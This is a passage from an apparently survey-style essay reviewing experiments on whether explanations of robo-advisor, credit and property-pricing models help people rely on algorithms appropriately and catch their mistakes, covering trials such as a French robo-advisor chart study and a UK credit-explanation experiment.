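The robo-advisor's customers register with an email address, start an investment simulation and fill in a questionnaire. It covers their income, wealth, financial knowledge and attitude to risk, how long they want to invest and how likely they are to need the money sooner. An algorithm turns the answers into a risk score from 2 to 10, and each score has a standard portfolio. The portfolio for a score of 2 has 15% in shares and most of the rest in a fund that protects the customer's capital. For a score of 6 it is half shares and half bonds, and for a score of 10 it is all shares.

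In the third step, the customer sees her recommended profile. She can accept it or choose another from a "Modify" panel that shows the alternatives side by side. In the last step, she signs the legal documents. All the contracts in the trial were for *assurance-vie*, a tax-efficient savings plan that French insurers offer.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of two groups when they registered, so anyone who went through the process twice saw the same version both times. One group saw only the recommended profile. The other group also saw a bar chart of the factors behind it, with bars for investment horizon, likelihood of withdrawing money, attitude to risk and financial capacity.

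Each bar in the chart showed an average across all customers with the same recommended profile, so the chart was less personal than it may have looked. Everyone who received a 9 saw the same chart, even if their answers were quite different. It could give customers an idea of what sort of person gets a 9, but not which of their answers had led to a 9 rather than a 7. The chart may also have been hard to read. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues describe the bars as the importance of each factor, but the axis labels were phrases such as "short-term" and "long-term". A customer could easily have taken a long bar to mean that people like her invest for a long time, rather than that the investment horizon counted heavily in the score.

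### What the chart changed

Over 105 days, 3,856 customers signed 4,645 contracts. Customers accepted the recommended profile in 54.63% of contracts without the chart and 55.26% of contracts with it (p = 0.666).

A high p-value doesn't by itself show that an explanation has no effect, because a small trial can miss a large one. A rough confidence interval is more informative. There were 2,354 contracts without the chart and 2,291 with it, so the standard error of the difference is

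√(0.5463 × 0.4537 ÷ 2,354 + 0.5526 × 0.4474 ÷ 2,291) ≈ 0.0146

or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is the observed difference of 0.63 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −2.2 to +3.5 points.

This calculation treats every contract as a separate person's decision, although some customers signed more than one. Even if those customers had made the same choice every time, the interval would only widen to roughly −3 to +4 points. Judging by this trial, a rise of five points or more is unlikely, but a rise of one or two points is still quite possible. The lemonade-stand experiment had only about 90 people per version of the advice, so comparisons between two versions had a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

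The overall acceptance rate doesn't show the large differences between customers. These differences were nearly the same with and without the chart. The rates below are calculated from the numbers of contracts and changed profiles that Boulu-Reshef and colleagues report.

| Recommended profile | Shares in the portfolio | Contracts | Accepted without the chart | Accepted with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
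| 2 to 6 | 15–50% | 1,069 | 85% | 84% |
| 7 | 60% | 391 | 65% | 65% |
| 8 | 70% | 1,120 | 48% | 49% |
| 9 | 80% | 1,869 | 36% | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 196 | 80% | 84% |

Customers rejected the recommended profile in 2,093 contracts, and in 1,645 of these they chose a riskier one. Among those who rejected a recommended 8, nearly three quarters chose 10, the portfolio made up entirely of shares. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many had decided on such a portfolio before they saw a recommendation. They also mention algorithm aversion as a possible reason why the chart failed, but that is less convincing, since a general dislike of algorithms wouldn't explain why the people who disagreed mostly wanted more risk.

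The chart didn't change how far people moved from the recommended profile either. Among customers who chose another profile, those who had seen the chart ended up 0.04 of a step higher relative to their recommendation than those who hadn't, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.19. They also didn't go through the process or open the "Modify" panel more often, or make more changes in it.

One subgroup seemed to be an exception. Among customers who chose a safer portfolio than the algorithm recommended, those who used a computer and had seen the chart moved down by about 0.4 of a step more. But this result rests on part of a group of only 448 contracts, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for whether customers had used the platform before. It also compares people selected for something they did after seeing the chart, so the groups may have differed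 for other reasons. A machine-learning search for customers who responded unusually flagged an effect on acceptance in 143 of the 4,645 contracts, about 3%, which is no more than chance would produce at the usual thresholds.

Customers' device and prior experience were more strongly associated with accepting the recommendation than the chart was. People using a phone had about 37% higher odds of accepting than people using a computer, and first-time users had about 39% higher odds than returning ones. Either difference would raise a 50% chance of accepting to about 58%. The researchers didn't assign device or experience at random, so neither is necessarily the cause. For example, customers with strong views about their portfolios might prefer to arrange them on a computer. First-time users also opened the "Modify" panel and changed their choices more often than returning users did, so their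 higher acceptance wasn't simply a result of clicking through without looking.

### Why acceptance is not enough

The algorithm was opaque to customers but not to the firm. It applied fixed weights to the customer's answers, and its designers could inspect all of it. The trial therefore can't show how customers would react to an explanation of a model that nobody fully understands. But unlike in many tests of such models, the researchers didn't have to worry that the explanation was a poor approximation, because they took the chart directly from the real scoring rule.

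For reasons of confidentiality, Boulu-Reshef and colleagues analysed only customers who signed a contract and did not disclose how many began the process. If the chart had driven away people who disliked their recommendation, acceptance among the rest would look too high. The two groups were close in size and similar in age, income and financial knowledge, so there is no sign that this happened on a large scale. The researchers also did not preregister the trial by publishing their analysis plan in advance. This matters less for a null result than for a positive one, since the usual danger is that researchers keep looking until they find an effect.

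A larger problem is that nobody knows which risk level was right for each customer. A customer who moved from 8 to 10 may have been reckless, or she may have had a secure pension that the algorithm weighted too lightly. The trial therefore measures acceptance but not calibrated reliance. Even if the chart had raised acceptance by ten points, we would not know whether customers were better off. In a review of transparency in robo-advice, Jonaityte (2026) warns that it can encourage overreliance by giving people a false sense of safety.

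A preregistered trial in China gives one reason not to treat a recommended score as the correct answer. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) studied a robo-advisor that asks new customers 11 questions and gives them a risk score between 18 and 89. The trial varied the order of the answer options, for instance whether the most risk-tolerant one came at the top or the bottom. The 10,000 investors in the trial put in 150 million yuan, or about $21 million. The order changed both their scores and what they bought, so part of any such score reflects the arbitrary order of the options. An accurate chart of how the answers produced the score would not reveal this, because the distortion is already in the answers.

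### Loan reviewers and the model's mistakes

Lending offers a better test because repayment shows whether approving a loan was a good decision. The test is still incomplete because applicants who never get a loan cannot show whether they would have repaid it, so wrongful rejections are harder to count than bad approvals.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied whether human reviewers worked with an algorithm, how much information the reviewers had about each borrower, and whether they saw an explanation of the algorithm's output. Reviewers with only extensive information or only explanations didn't improve on the algorithm. When reviewers had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the algorithm alone.

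Lu and Zhang argue that combining a thick file with an explanation made reviewers think again. A reviewer who sees which factors the algorithm used may notice that one of them should be read differently because of something else in the file that the algorithm overlooked. Reviewers with a thin file have nothing to check the explanation against, and those with a thick file but no explanation don't know which facts the algorithm has already taken into account. The combination also narrowed gender gaps and made the predictions more accurate. The gain in accuracy matters because a reviewer can reduce defaults simply by turning more people down.

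Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied loan reviewers in a field experiment with a similar design. Reviewers had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. The reviewers and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the gain depended on the scenario. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that seeing the rationale helped reviewers choose better when to disagree with the algorithm, without making them disagree much more often.

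Suppose an algorithm gets 100 out of 1,000 applications wrong, and a reviewer overrides it 50 times. If 20 of her overrides fall on its mistakes, she corrects 20 decisions and spoils 30 good ones, leaving 110 mistakes. If an explanation raises that 20 to 35, she corrects 35 and spoils 15, leaving 80. She follows the algorithm 95% of the time in both cases, so a study that measured only how often people accept its advice, as the French trial did, would show no effect from the explanation.

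The reviewers' best clue that the algorithm might be wrong was a conflict between signals in its output, which Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting her steady income and clean repayment record. Reviewers were more likely to override the algorithm in such cases, and these overrides were more likely to improve the decision. Reviewers whose way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's also disagreed with it more, but this did not improve their joint decisions. According to Lu, too much disagreement made those decisions worse. The gains came mainly from approving creditworthy people whom the algorithm would have rejected, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

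These two papers are the strongest field evidence that an explanation can help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Lu and Zhang worked on both, and the designs are so similar that the results should not count as two independent confirmations. The results also differ in one respect, since reviewers without an explanation contributed nothing detectable in one paper but at least something in the other.

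Explanations may have helped these reviewers by showing them what information the model already had. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people misjudge when their own insight is worth more than an algorithm's, tested a remedy in laboratory experiments outside finance. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, listing the algorithm's inputs reduces the mistake because people can then tell whether it already has the information they were about to add.

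Like the well-informed reviewer, Ana knows far more about her own life than a questionnaire covers. But a chart of the average customer with her score wouldn't show her how the algorithm had used her own answers. At most, she could notice that she wasn't much like the average. A local explanation might have helped the French customers more, but the trial did not test one.

### Lenders who could adjust the model but not see inside it

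Professionals can sometimes improve on a model without any explanation of how it works. In *Machine + Man*, published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2020, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later, which in effect makes the suppliers lenders. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service that used a neural network to predict late payment. It gave each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

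At the end of November 2018, a random half of the 428 lenders got a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The service told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw the recommendation as a fixed number, though many could still depart from it within their employers' rules. Neither group received an explanation of how the network worked, so the experiment tests the effect of giving lenders more control over an opaque model.

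Lenders with the slider departed from the recommendations by 18% more than the comparison group did. They cut many customers' limits a little and raised a smaller number by a lot, without lending more overall. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the comparison group's, so on average they had adjusted the limits in the right direction.

The benefit came almost entirely from private companies that had no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with an online presence, lenders with the slider did no better than the others. The reason may be that people add value where the model has little data and they have some knowledge of their own. One lender had on file a customer's assurance that it would eventually pay, because the lender had been "cool enough" to give it 45 days' credit from the start. The credit model probably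 lacked that information. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes a field experiment at an American car-parts retailer that is consistent with this explanation. Letting staff adjust the inputs to an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, and products with little sales history were among those that gained most.

Lenders with the slider did worse on late payment when several suppliers competed for the same customer. Judged by repayment alone, they relied on the model too little in these cases. But their sales orders also rose by 68% more than the comparison group's, which suggests that some of them knowingly accepted more risk to win business. Repayment is an imperfect measure of whether the lender or the model was right if the lender has other goals. The orders data cover each lender's total sales, however, so the researchers couldn't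 check whether the extra orders came from the customers who received more credit.

The findings also call for caution because the follow-up was short, the researchers did not preregister their comparisons between types of borrower, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The service didn't record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The findings above therefore don't mean that lenders should generally prefer human judgment to a model, since the reviewers and suppliers did well by correcting a good model in a minority of cases.

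*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed a company whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they gathered information that was hard to put into numbers, and less when they were tired or averse to algorithms, or had interests that conflicted with the company's. The study is observational, so these differences may have other causes, but it suggests that an explanation may do little for a reviewer who is tired or who gains from approving a loan whether or not the borrower repays.

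### Why field and laboratory results differ

The laboratory and field results differ less than they first seem to. Like the French result, several of the experiments described earlier conflict with the idea that explanations reliably make people follow an algorithm. The short rationale that Choi and colleagues gave Korean pension savers made no detectable difference either. In another French study, *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (2023), participants used a simplified robo-advisor built for the study. Explanations based on the model's inputs improved neither their understanding nor their ability to rely on the advice appropriately, although wordier explanations made them trust the robo-advisor more.

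Some differences remain, and customers' existing plans are probably the most important reason. People running a virtual lemonade stand have no settled opinion beforehand about how many cups to make, but many of the French customers seem to have already wanted a portfolio of only shares. A chart about the typical holder of a slightly safer portfolio gave them no reason to change their minds. The chart probably didn't surprise the other customers either, because most people would guess that a robo-advisor recommends more shares to those who can invest for a long time and tolerate losses.

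Customers can also be less attentive than laboratory participants. Haubitz and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test, whereas a robo-advisor's customer can ignore a chart. The French trial counted clicks, which don't show whether anyone read the chart. *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope with Limited Attention and Reduce Overdraft Fees* (2025), a field experiment in the same special issue, tested warnings from a money-management app that predicted when customers were about to overdraw their accounts. Many did nothing, even though they had no reason to doubt the warning and stood to pay a fee. Simpler messages got more of them to act. A detailed explanation might therefore be less effective on a phone than in a laboratory where people have to read it.

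Firms' customers are also a selected group. People who strongly distrust algorithms are unlikely to sign up with a robo-advisor, so an explanation during sign-up can't win them over. A laboratory experiment may include such people, and an explanation could affect them more. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that involving a human adviser raised the uptake of AI advice at a European savings bank, but that is a different change from adding an explanation.

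Professionals may differ from laboratory participants for other reasons. Experienced people sometimes pay little attention to a model's output, so an explanation has little reliance to change. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment outside finance, in selective college admissions, where showing staff a more favourable algorithmic score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Loan reviewers are also shown explanations as part of their job, whereas people who have to ask for them may not bother. In a second experiment by Chan, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

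Higher stakes are a less obvious reason for the difference. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2025), an experiment on estimating Airbnb prices, found that paying people for performance made them rely more on algorithmic advice.

The length of the studies may matter more. In the lemonade-stand experiment, the possible benefit of fuller descriptions appeared only after the algorithm had made a costly mistake. The French trial stopped when customers signed their contracts, so Boulu-Reshef and colleagues did not observe whether customers later put in more money, changed their portfolios or sold after a loss. An explanation might still help investors stay with a sensible portfolio when the market falls, but testing this would require following the same customers through a downturn.

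## Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

The loan reviewers in the previous section seem to have used explanations to decide when to overrule an algorithm. But they were professionals, and they did best when they had detailed information about each borrower. Belton and colleagues gave ordinary consumers a similar task, and those who read about the algorithm's logic were worse overall at spotting wrong decisions, although some of these explanations helped slightly with one kind of error.

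Researchers can only test whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes by using outputs known to be wrong. In most of the experiments in this section, unlike in most of those described so far, they planted mistakes or picked cases that a model was bound to get wrong.

### Five credit decisions, three of them wrong

Belton and colleagues recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to imagine applying for a credit card. Participants saw an applicant's profile and were told to treat it as accurate and as their own. They then read a message from the lender that accepted or rejected the application and explained how an algorithm had helped with the decision. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for each correct answer. Each participant was warned that the algorithm could make errors, then judged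 five applications in random order.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations:

- The data list showed all six facts available to the algorithm: recent debt collection accounts, late payments, the share of existing credit paid off, the share of the credit limit in use, income and total credit limit. Next to each figure stood its source and the average for past applicants. The message said that the algorithm didn't always consider all six, but not which ones it had used.
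- The feature explanation showed only the facts that the algorithm had used for this applicant. Each had a label such as "most important" and a note on whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- The combined explanation added the averages and sources to the feature explanation.
- The combined explanation with the rule also gave the exact condition behind the decision, for instance that the algorithm rejects anyone with a debt collection account opened in the past two years.

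The data list is close to a global explanation, and the other three are local.

The algorithm was a small decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers built it from the regulator's credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They then wrote one case that the tree correctly accepted, one that it correctly rejected and three that it wrongly rejected.

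One of the wrong rejections came from a false data entry. The profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message listed one. The applicant was otherwise identical to the one the algorithm had correctly accepted.

In another case, the algorithm put too much weight on the applicant's one debt collection account and ignored everything else. The account was real, but he also earned £180,000, had no late payments, had paid off all his credit and was using only 11% of his limit.

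In the remaining case, the algorithm did not use a relevant fact, the applicant's income of £280,000. It rejected her because she had made one late payment, had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of a £2,000 limit.

Participants could confirm the false entry by comparing the message with the profile. They had no similar check for the other two errors, where the algorithm had applied its rule correctly and participants had to judge for themselves that the rule was bad.

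### What the explanations did to people's judgment

The table gives the result for the data list and then, for each of the other explanations, the difference from it in percentage points.

| | Data list | Feature explanation | Combined | Combined with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
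| Accepted the correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged: false data entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged: too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged: relevant fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which fact mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

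Participants who saw the data list caught 2.2 of the three wrong decisions on average, while those who saw the rule caught 1.8. The explanations made no detectable difference to how people judged the two correct decisions, which more than 90% of every group accepted. More information about the logic therefore increased overreliance without reducing underreliance, which was already rare.

The rejections alone show how well participants told good decisions from bad ones. With the data list, they challenged 73% of the wrong rejections on average, and at most 6% challenged the correct rejection, a gap of 67 points. With the rule, the gap was 55 points. If one rejection in ten were wrong, for the same mixture of reasons as in the experiment, 100 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would have good grounds to complain. About 73 of them would do so after reading the data list and about 61 after reading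 the rule. In either case, up to 54 of the other 900 would complain without good grounds.

The lender's message also warned applicants that it would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason, so it matters whether people knew what had gone wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the share of successful challengers who then picked the right reason from a list. Multiplying this by the share who challenged gives the proportion of all participants who both caught the error and understood it. For the false data entry, that was 63% with the data list and 73 to 75% with the other explanations, a much larger benefit than the 2 points in the table. For the ignored income, it was 31% with the data list and only 14 to 16% with the others. Explanations of the logic made people clearly better at diagnosing a false entry and about half as likely to diagnose a missing consideration.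 (The comparison is less useful for the remaining error, because most people who caught it said that the algorithm had ignored something relevant, which was also true.)

People who read about the algorithm's logic were more likely to know which fact it weighted most heavily, and more of them felt they had enough information. But they were worse at judging whether it should have weighted the facts that way.

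The FCA survey asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". People could feel more able to argue with a lender after reading its reasons without believing they had become better at spotting errors. But the groups that reported more confidence challenged fewer wrong decisions, so their answers were a poor guide to how well the explanation would protect them.

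### Why might the logic get in the way?

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that people notice errors less easily when they have more to read. This fits the false data entry well, since it stood out more in the feature explanation, which had a single row, than in the data list, which had six. But it fits the other errors poorly. When the algorithm put too much weight on one fact, the feature explanation again had only one row, yet people who read it caught the error less often than people who read six rows.

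They also suggest that explaining an algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether it followed its rule instead of whether the rule is sound. For example, an applicant reads that the lender rejects anyone with a recent debt collection account. She has one, so the decision makes sense to her, and she may not ask whether one debt should outweigh an income of £180,000.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing the combined explanation with and without the rule, since the two messages were otherwise identical. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who caught the error by 12 points when the algorithm put too much weight on one fact, by 5 points when it ignored a relevant fact, and by 2 points when a data entry was false. The rule added only a sentence or two, so the extra reading seems unlikely to explain the 12-point drop.

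The data list may have succeeded for another reason: it was a convenient summary for judging the applicant, whatever it revealed about the algorithm. The experiment can't rule this out. The list put the applicant's income of £280,000 beside the average of £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants could find it in the profile but had no average to compare it with. This could explain why the feature explanation did worse than the list, but not why adding the rule made things even worse.

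The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the data list helped people or only did less harm than the other explanations. Belton and colleagues left out such a group because they thought that asking people to judge a decision with no information about it would not be very informative. Each type of error also appeared in only one invented case, and the case with the ignored income is debatable. A sensible lender might well reject someone who earns £280,000 and still can't keep up with a £2,000 credit card. The researchers counted the rejection as wrong because it didn't match their own prediction of missed payments, but some of the participants who accepted it may have had good reason to.

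All three wrong decisions were rejections, so anyone who challenged every rejection and agreed with the one acceptance would have scored 80%, almost as high as the best group. Participants weren't doing this, since nearly all accepted the correct rejection. But because the error rate was high, suspicion would have been right more often than it is in real life. The decision tree was also simple enough for the researchers to state its rule in full, which a lender using a neural network couldn't do.

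### A flat with three bathrooms

An older paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), found a similar problem with a different kind of model, in property pricing rather than financial advice. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 Americans estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The paper appeared at a major human-computer interaction conference in 2021.

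The model predicted the price of a flat from a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Each participant was shown one version, and some saw its weights while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats, and in nearly every case the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed. Before the test, participants practised on ten flats and saw the true prices, which gave them some idea of how accurate the model was.

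In the first experiment (1,250 people), participants who saw the two-input model's weights predicted its output for ordinary flats better than anyone else. But they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have improved their own estimates, because the model's estimates of these flats were more accurate than theirs.

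The model also didn't account for whether a flat's bathrooms were in proportion to its bedrooms, a weakness visible in its weights. The last flat in the test, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at $700,000 more than it would have with one bathroom. People who could see "$350,000 per bathroom" on the screen stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't see the weights (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, had the same result.

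Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat itself. Another possibility was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in mind. Participants had first guessed the model's prediction, and those who could see the weights guessed more accurately, so they had a higher number in mind when they gave their own estimate.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the price of every flat before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, seeing the weights did not detectably change how far people departed from the model's prediction for the flat with three bathrooms (p = 0.85).

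The fourth experiment no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction. Some of the 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices (p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess about the model can't fully explain the effect. With the message, people moved further from the model's prices whether or not they saw the weights, and seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference. This was much clearer for one of the two unusual flats (p = 0.996) than for the other (p = 0.10), where a smaller harmful effect may have remained.

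The participants had no financial reason to look hard, because they were paid a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy. The invented flats had no true price, so the researchers could only measure how far people moved away from a prediction that was plainly too high. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights had no detectable effect on how far people departed from the model in the first two experiments. However, a later, unplanned analysis found that people who saw the weights ended up further from the actual sale price.

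Even so, the pattern resembles that in the credit experiment. People who saw the simpler model's weights understood it better but were no better at catching its largest mistake, even though the information they needed was on the screen. A warning about the flat did help, and forming their own view first may have helped too, but neither explains anything about the model.

### A robo-advisor with wrong recommendations

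The French study of a simplified robo-advisor, mentioned in the previous section, tested explanations with both correct and incorrect advice (Bertrand, 2023, *Quel degré de contrôle*). The robo-advisor, Robex, recommended *assurance-vie* plans to 256 paid participants based on details such as their goals, financial knowledge, appetite for risk and existing investments. Half of them got a correct recommendation and half an incorrect one. Each half had four groups of 32, one of which saw no explanation, while the other three saw a fixed chart, an adjustable chart or a conversational text.

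The explanations linked the participant's own characteristics to the plan and described the effects of the more complicated characteristics. French insurance law requires distributors to give this kind of reasoning for why a contract suits the customer's needs. Participants without an explanation still saw definitions and a description of the plan. Everyone then said whether the proposal seemed suited to their situation and answered factual questions, such as how risky the plan was on a scale of 1 to 5.

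The explanations improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance. Bertrand found that people understood the incorrect recommendations less well than the correct ones but didn't necessarily reject them. The extra trust that came with the conversational text sometimes harmed users, according to *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*.

The study is too small to show that explanations of this kind are useless. To test whether a chart helps people to tell good advice from bad, one has to take the gap in acceptance between correct and incorrect recommendations, and compare the gap with the chart to the gap without it. That involves four groups of 32. If about half of people accept, the standard error of the comparison is

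√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 35 points either way. Pooling all three formats only reduces it to about 28 points. A chart that widened the gap by 15 points would be very valuable, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

There is still good reason to expect such explanations to fail. Users' lack of financial knowledge was one of the main themes in Bertrand's summary of what they had said about their needs. Suppose Robex recommends a cautious plan to a customer and explains that she has never held risky investments. She can confirm that this is true. But to see that the plan is wrong, she would have to know which plan suits someone with that history, and people go to a robo-advisor because they don't know that.

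### Ranges instead of single numbers

A more recent experiment had a more encouraging result. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. The 236 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, estimated the values of Dutch houses with help from a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees.

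One group saw feature-importance scores. Another saw a counterfactual explanation, which described a single alternative house with the exact changes that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000. A third group saw what the researchers call an interval-based counterfactual, which gave a range for each feature instead of an exact value. For example, the third group might see that a living area of 95 to 105 square metres would have lowered the prediction by €50,000, where the second group would see 100 square metres.

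In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the house, the model's estimate and the explanation, then gave their own estimate and learned the true value. Participants who saw ranges made smaller errors than those who saw no explanation (p < 0.05). The single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and the importance scores (p = 0.16) had no statistically significant effect. In 30 later rounds, participants saw only the house and chose whether the model's estimate or their own would count towards their chance of winning a gift card. Those who had seen ranges chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation (p < 0.01). That difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features, because every group then relied on the model most of the time.

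Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior is too strong. Each group had only about 59 people, so single counterfactuals could easily be nearly as good as ranges.

The experiment also doesn't show that ranges help people catch mistakes. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model, so anyone who simply moved closer to every prediction would usually have done better. When participants chose between the model and themselves, they hadn't yet seen the model's estimate for that house or any explanation of it, so they could only express a general willingness to rely on the model. The researchers say a study would need to vary the model's accuracy to show whether the extra trust was warranted. They also found that, in rounds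 without the model's help, no explanation had made people better at estimating house prices or guessing the model's predictions.

Ranges might still help people check a prediction. A buyer who sees an importance score for living area learns that size matters, which she already knew. A range shows her roughly how much smaller the house would have to be for the model to lower its prediction by €50,000. If she knows what extra space costs in her town, she can judge whether that is absurd. A single counterfactual gives some of the same information, but a range makes it easier to see that the exact number is unimportant. Testing this would require a model that is sometimes badly wrong about the value of space, and a count of how often people notice.

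### An explanation has to make the answer easier to check

The experiments fit together reasonably well if explanations help people catch mistakes only when they make the answer easier to check. A useful check is one that a wrong answer is more likely to fail than a right one. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. After an output has passed a check,

odds that it is right = odds before the check × P(pass if right) ÷ P(pass if wrong)

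Suppose a lender's model is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a given decision is right are 9 to 1. A rejected applicant reads the lender's rule and confirms that it was applied to her correctly. If the lender always applies its rule, right and wrong decisions all pass this check, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. She has learned how the lender reached its decision, but she has no more reason than before to think it was right.

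Now suppose that half of the model's errors come from false entries in people's records, and that an applicant who checks her entries against what she knows about herself would notice nine out of ten false ones. A wrong decision passes this check with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a right one with probability 1. If she finds no false entries, the odds that the decision is right rise from 9 to 1 to about 16 to 1 (9 ÷ 0.55). Applicants would catch 45% of wrong decisions this way.

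In the credit experiment, the explanations of the logic worked well for the one error that people could find by checking the rule, but badly where checking the rule could only reassure them. The professional loan reviewers could also check for conflicts within the algorithm's own output in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and could check the borrower's file in Lu and Zhang's. The warning about the flat with three bathrooms showed people where to look, which left them much less to check themselves.

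Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest building such warnings into decision aids by training a second model to recognise unusual cases. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them. Their experiments support these ideas but don't test them all directly. For instance, the experiment in which people gave their own estimates first differed from the earlier ones in several ways at once, and participants had much less practice with the model.

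This account has a gap because none of these experiments varied only how easy the explanation was to check. The false entry in the credit experiment was also easy to catch with any explanation, and the data list exposed it too. A better test would give everyone the same faulty recommendation and an equally long explanation, and vary only whether the explanation mentioned something people could verify.

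How much an explanation helps an investor depends on the kind of mistake. Ana may notice that her app has used outdated earnings, and she can certainly notice if it has her age wrong. But she can't check whether fast earnings growth leads to high returns, and an explanation that mentions earnings growth will sound just as sensible in a year when it doesn't. Much of the error in a one-year forecast for a share fund comes from events that nobody could have put into the model, so no explanation will reveal them when she has to decide.

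The explanation also has to describe the model accurately. It did in the credit experiment, because the researchers could read it off the decision tree. For a complicated model, firms often have to use approximations. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes some common ones. One fits a simple model around a single prediction. Another shuffles one input's values among all the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. According to Bank Underground, a major concern is that such methods assume the inputs are independent of one another.

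The inputs to a lending model are rarely independent. People with high incomes tend to have high credit limits, so shuffling only the incomes to measure how much the model relies on them produces combinations that few real applicants have, such as a £15,000 income and a £40,000 limit. It can also make income look unimportant, because the model can still get much of the same information from the credit limit. A rejected applicant who reads that her income barely counted has little reason to check that the lender recorded it correctly, even if a wrong income figure led to the rejection.

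## Do explanations improve users' own beliefs, or only their confidence?

Someone who reads why a model expects a borrower to default may form a new view of what makes people creditworthy and apply it later when judging borrowers without the model. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested this by having people make the same decisions before and after working with a model. Explanations changed people's beliefs, while predictions alone did not. In the first of the two experiments, the new beliefs made people's decisions worse.

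### Lending to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 online participants played an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money and either keeps them or lends them all to a stranger. If she lends, the borrower holds 30 units and can keep everything or give back 10, which the researchers double. The investor ends with 20 units if he repays and nothing if he doesn't, so to maximise her expected earnings she should lend whenever she thinks the chance of repayment is above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

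Investors saw ten facts about each borrower: five standard personality traits (including agreeableness), competitiveness, patience, gender, whether they had older siblings, and whether they had younger siblings. The researchers chose facts that helped predict repayment but that few people would have strong opinions about.

Investors first judged ten borrowers without help. They then judged 20 others with a prediction from a model that used the same ten facts they saw. About half of the investors saw only whether the model predicted repayment. The rest also saw a feature-importance chart for each borrower. Bauer and colleagues told them that a green bar marked evidence for repayment, a red bar marked evidence against it, and the bar's length showed how much the trait counted. Finally, all the investors judged the original ten borrowers again without help. They didn't know that the borrowers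 were the same, and they learned no results until the end.

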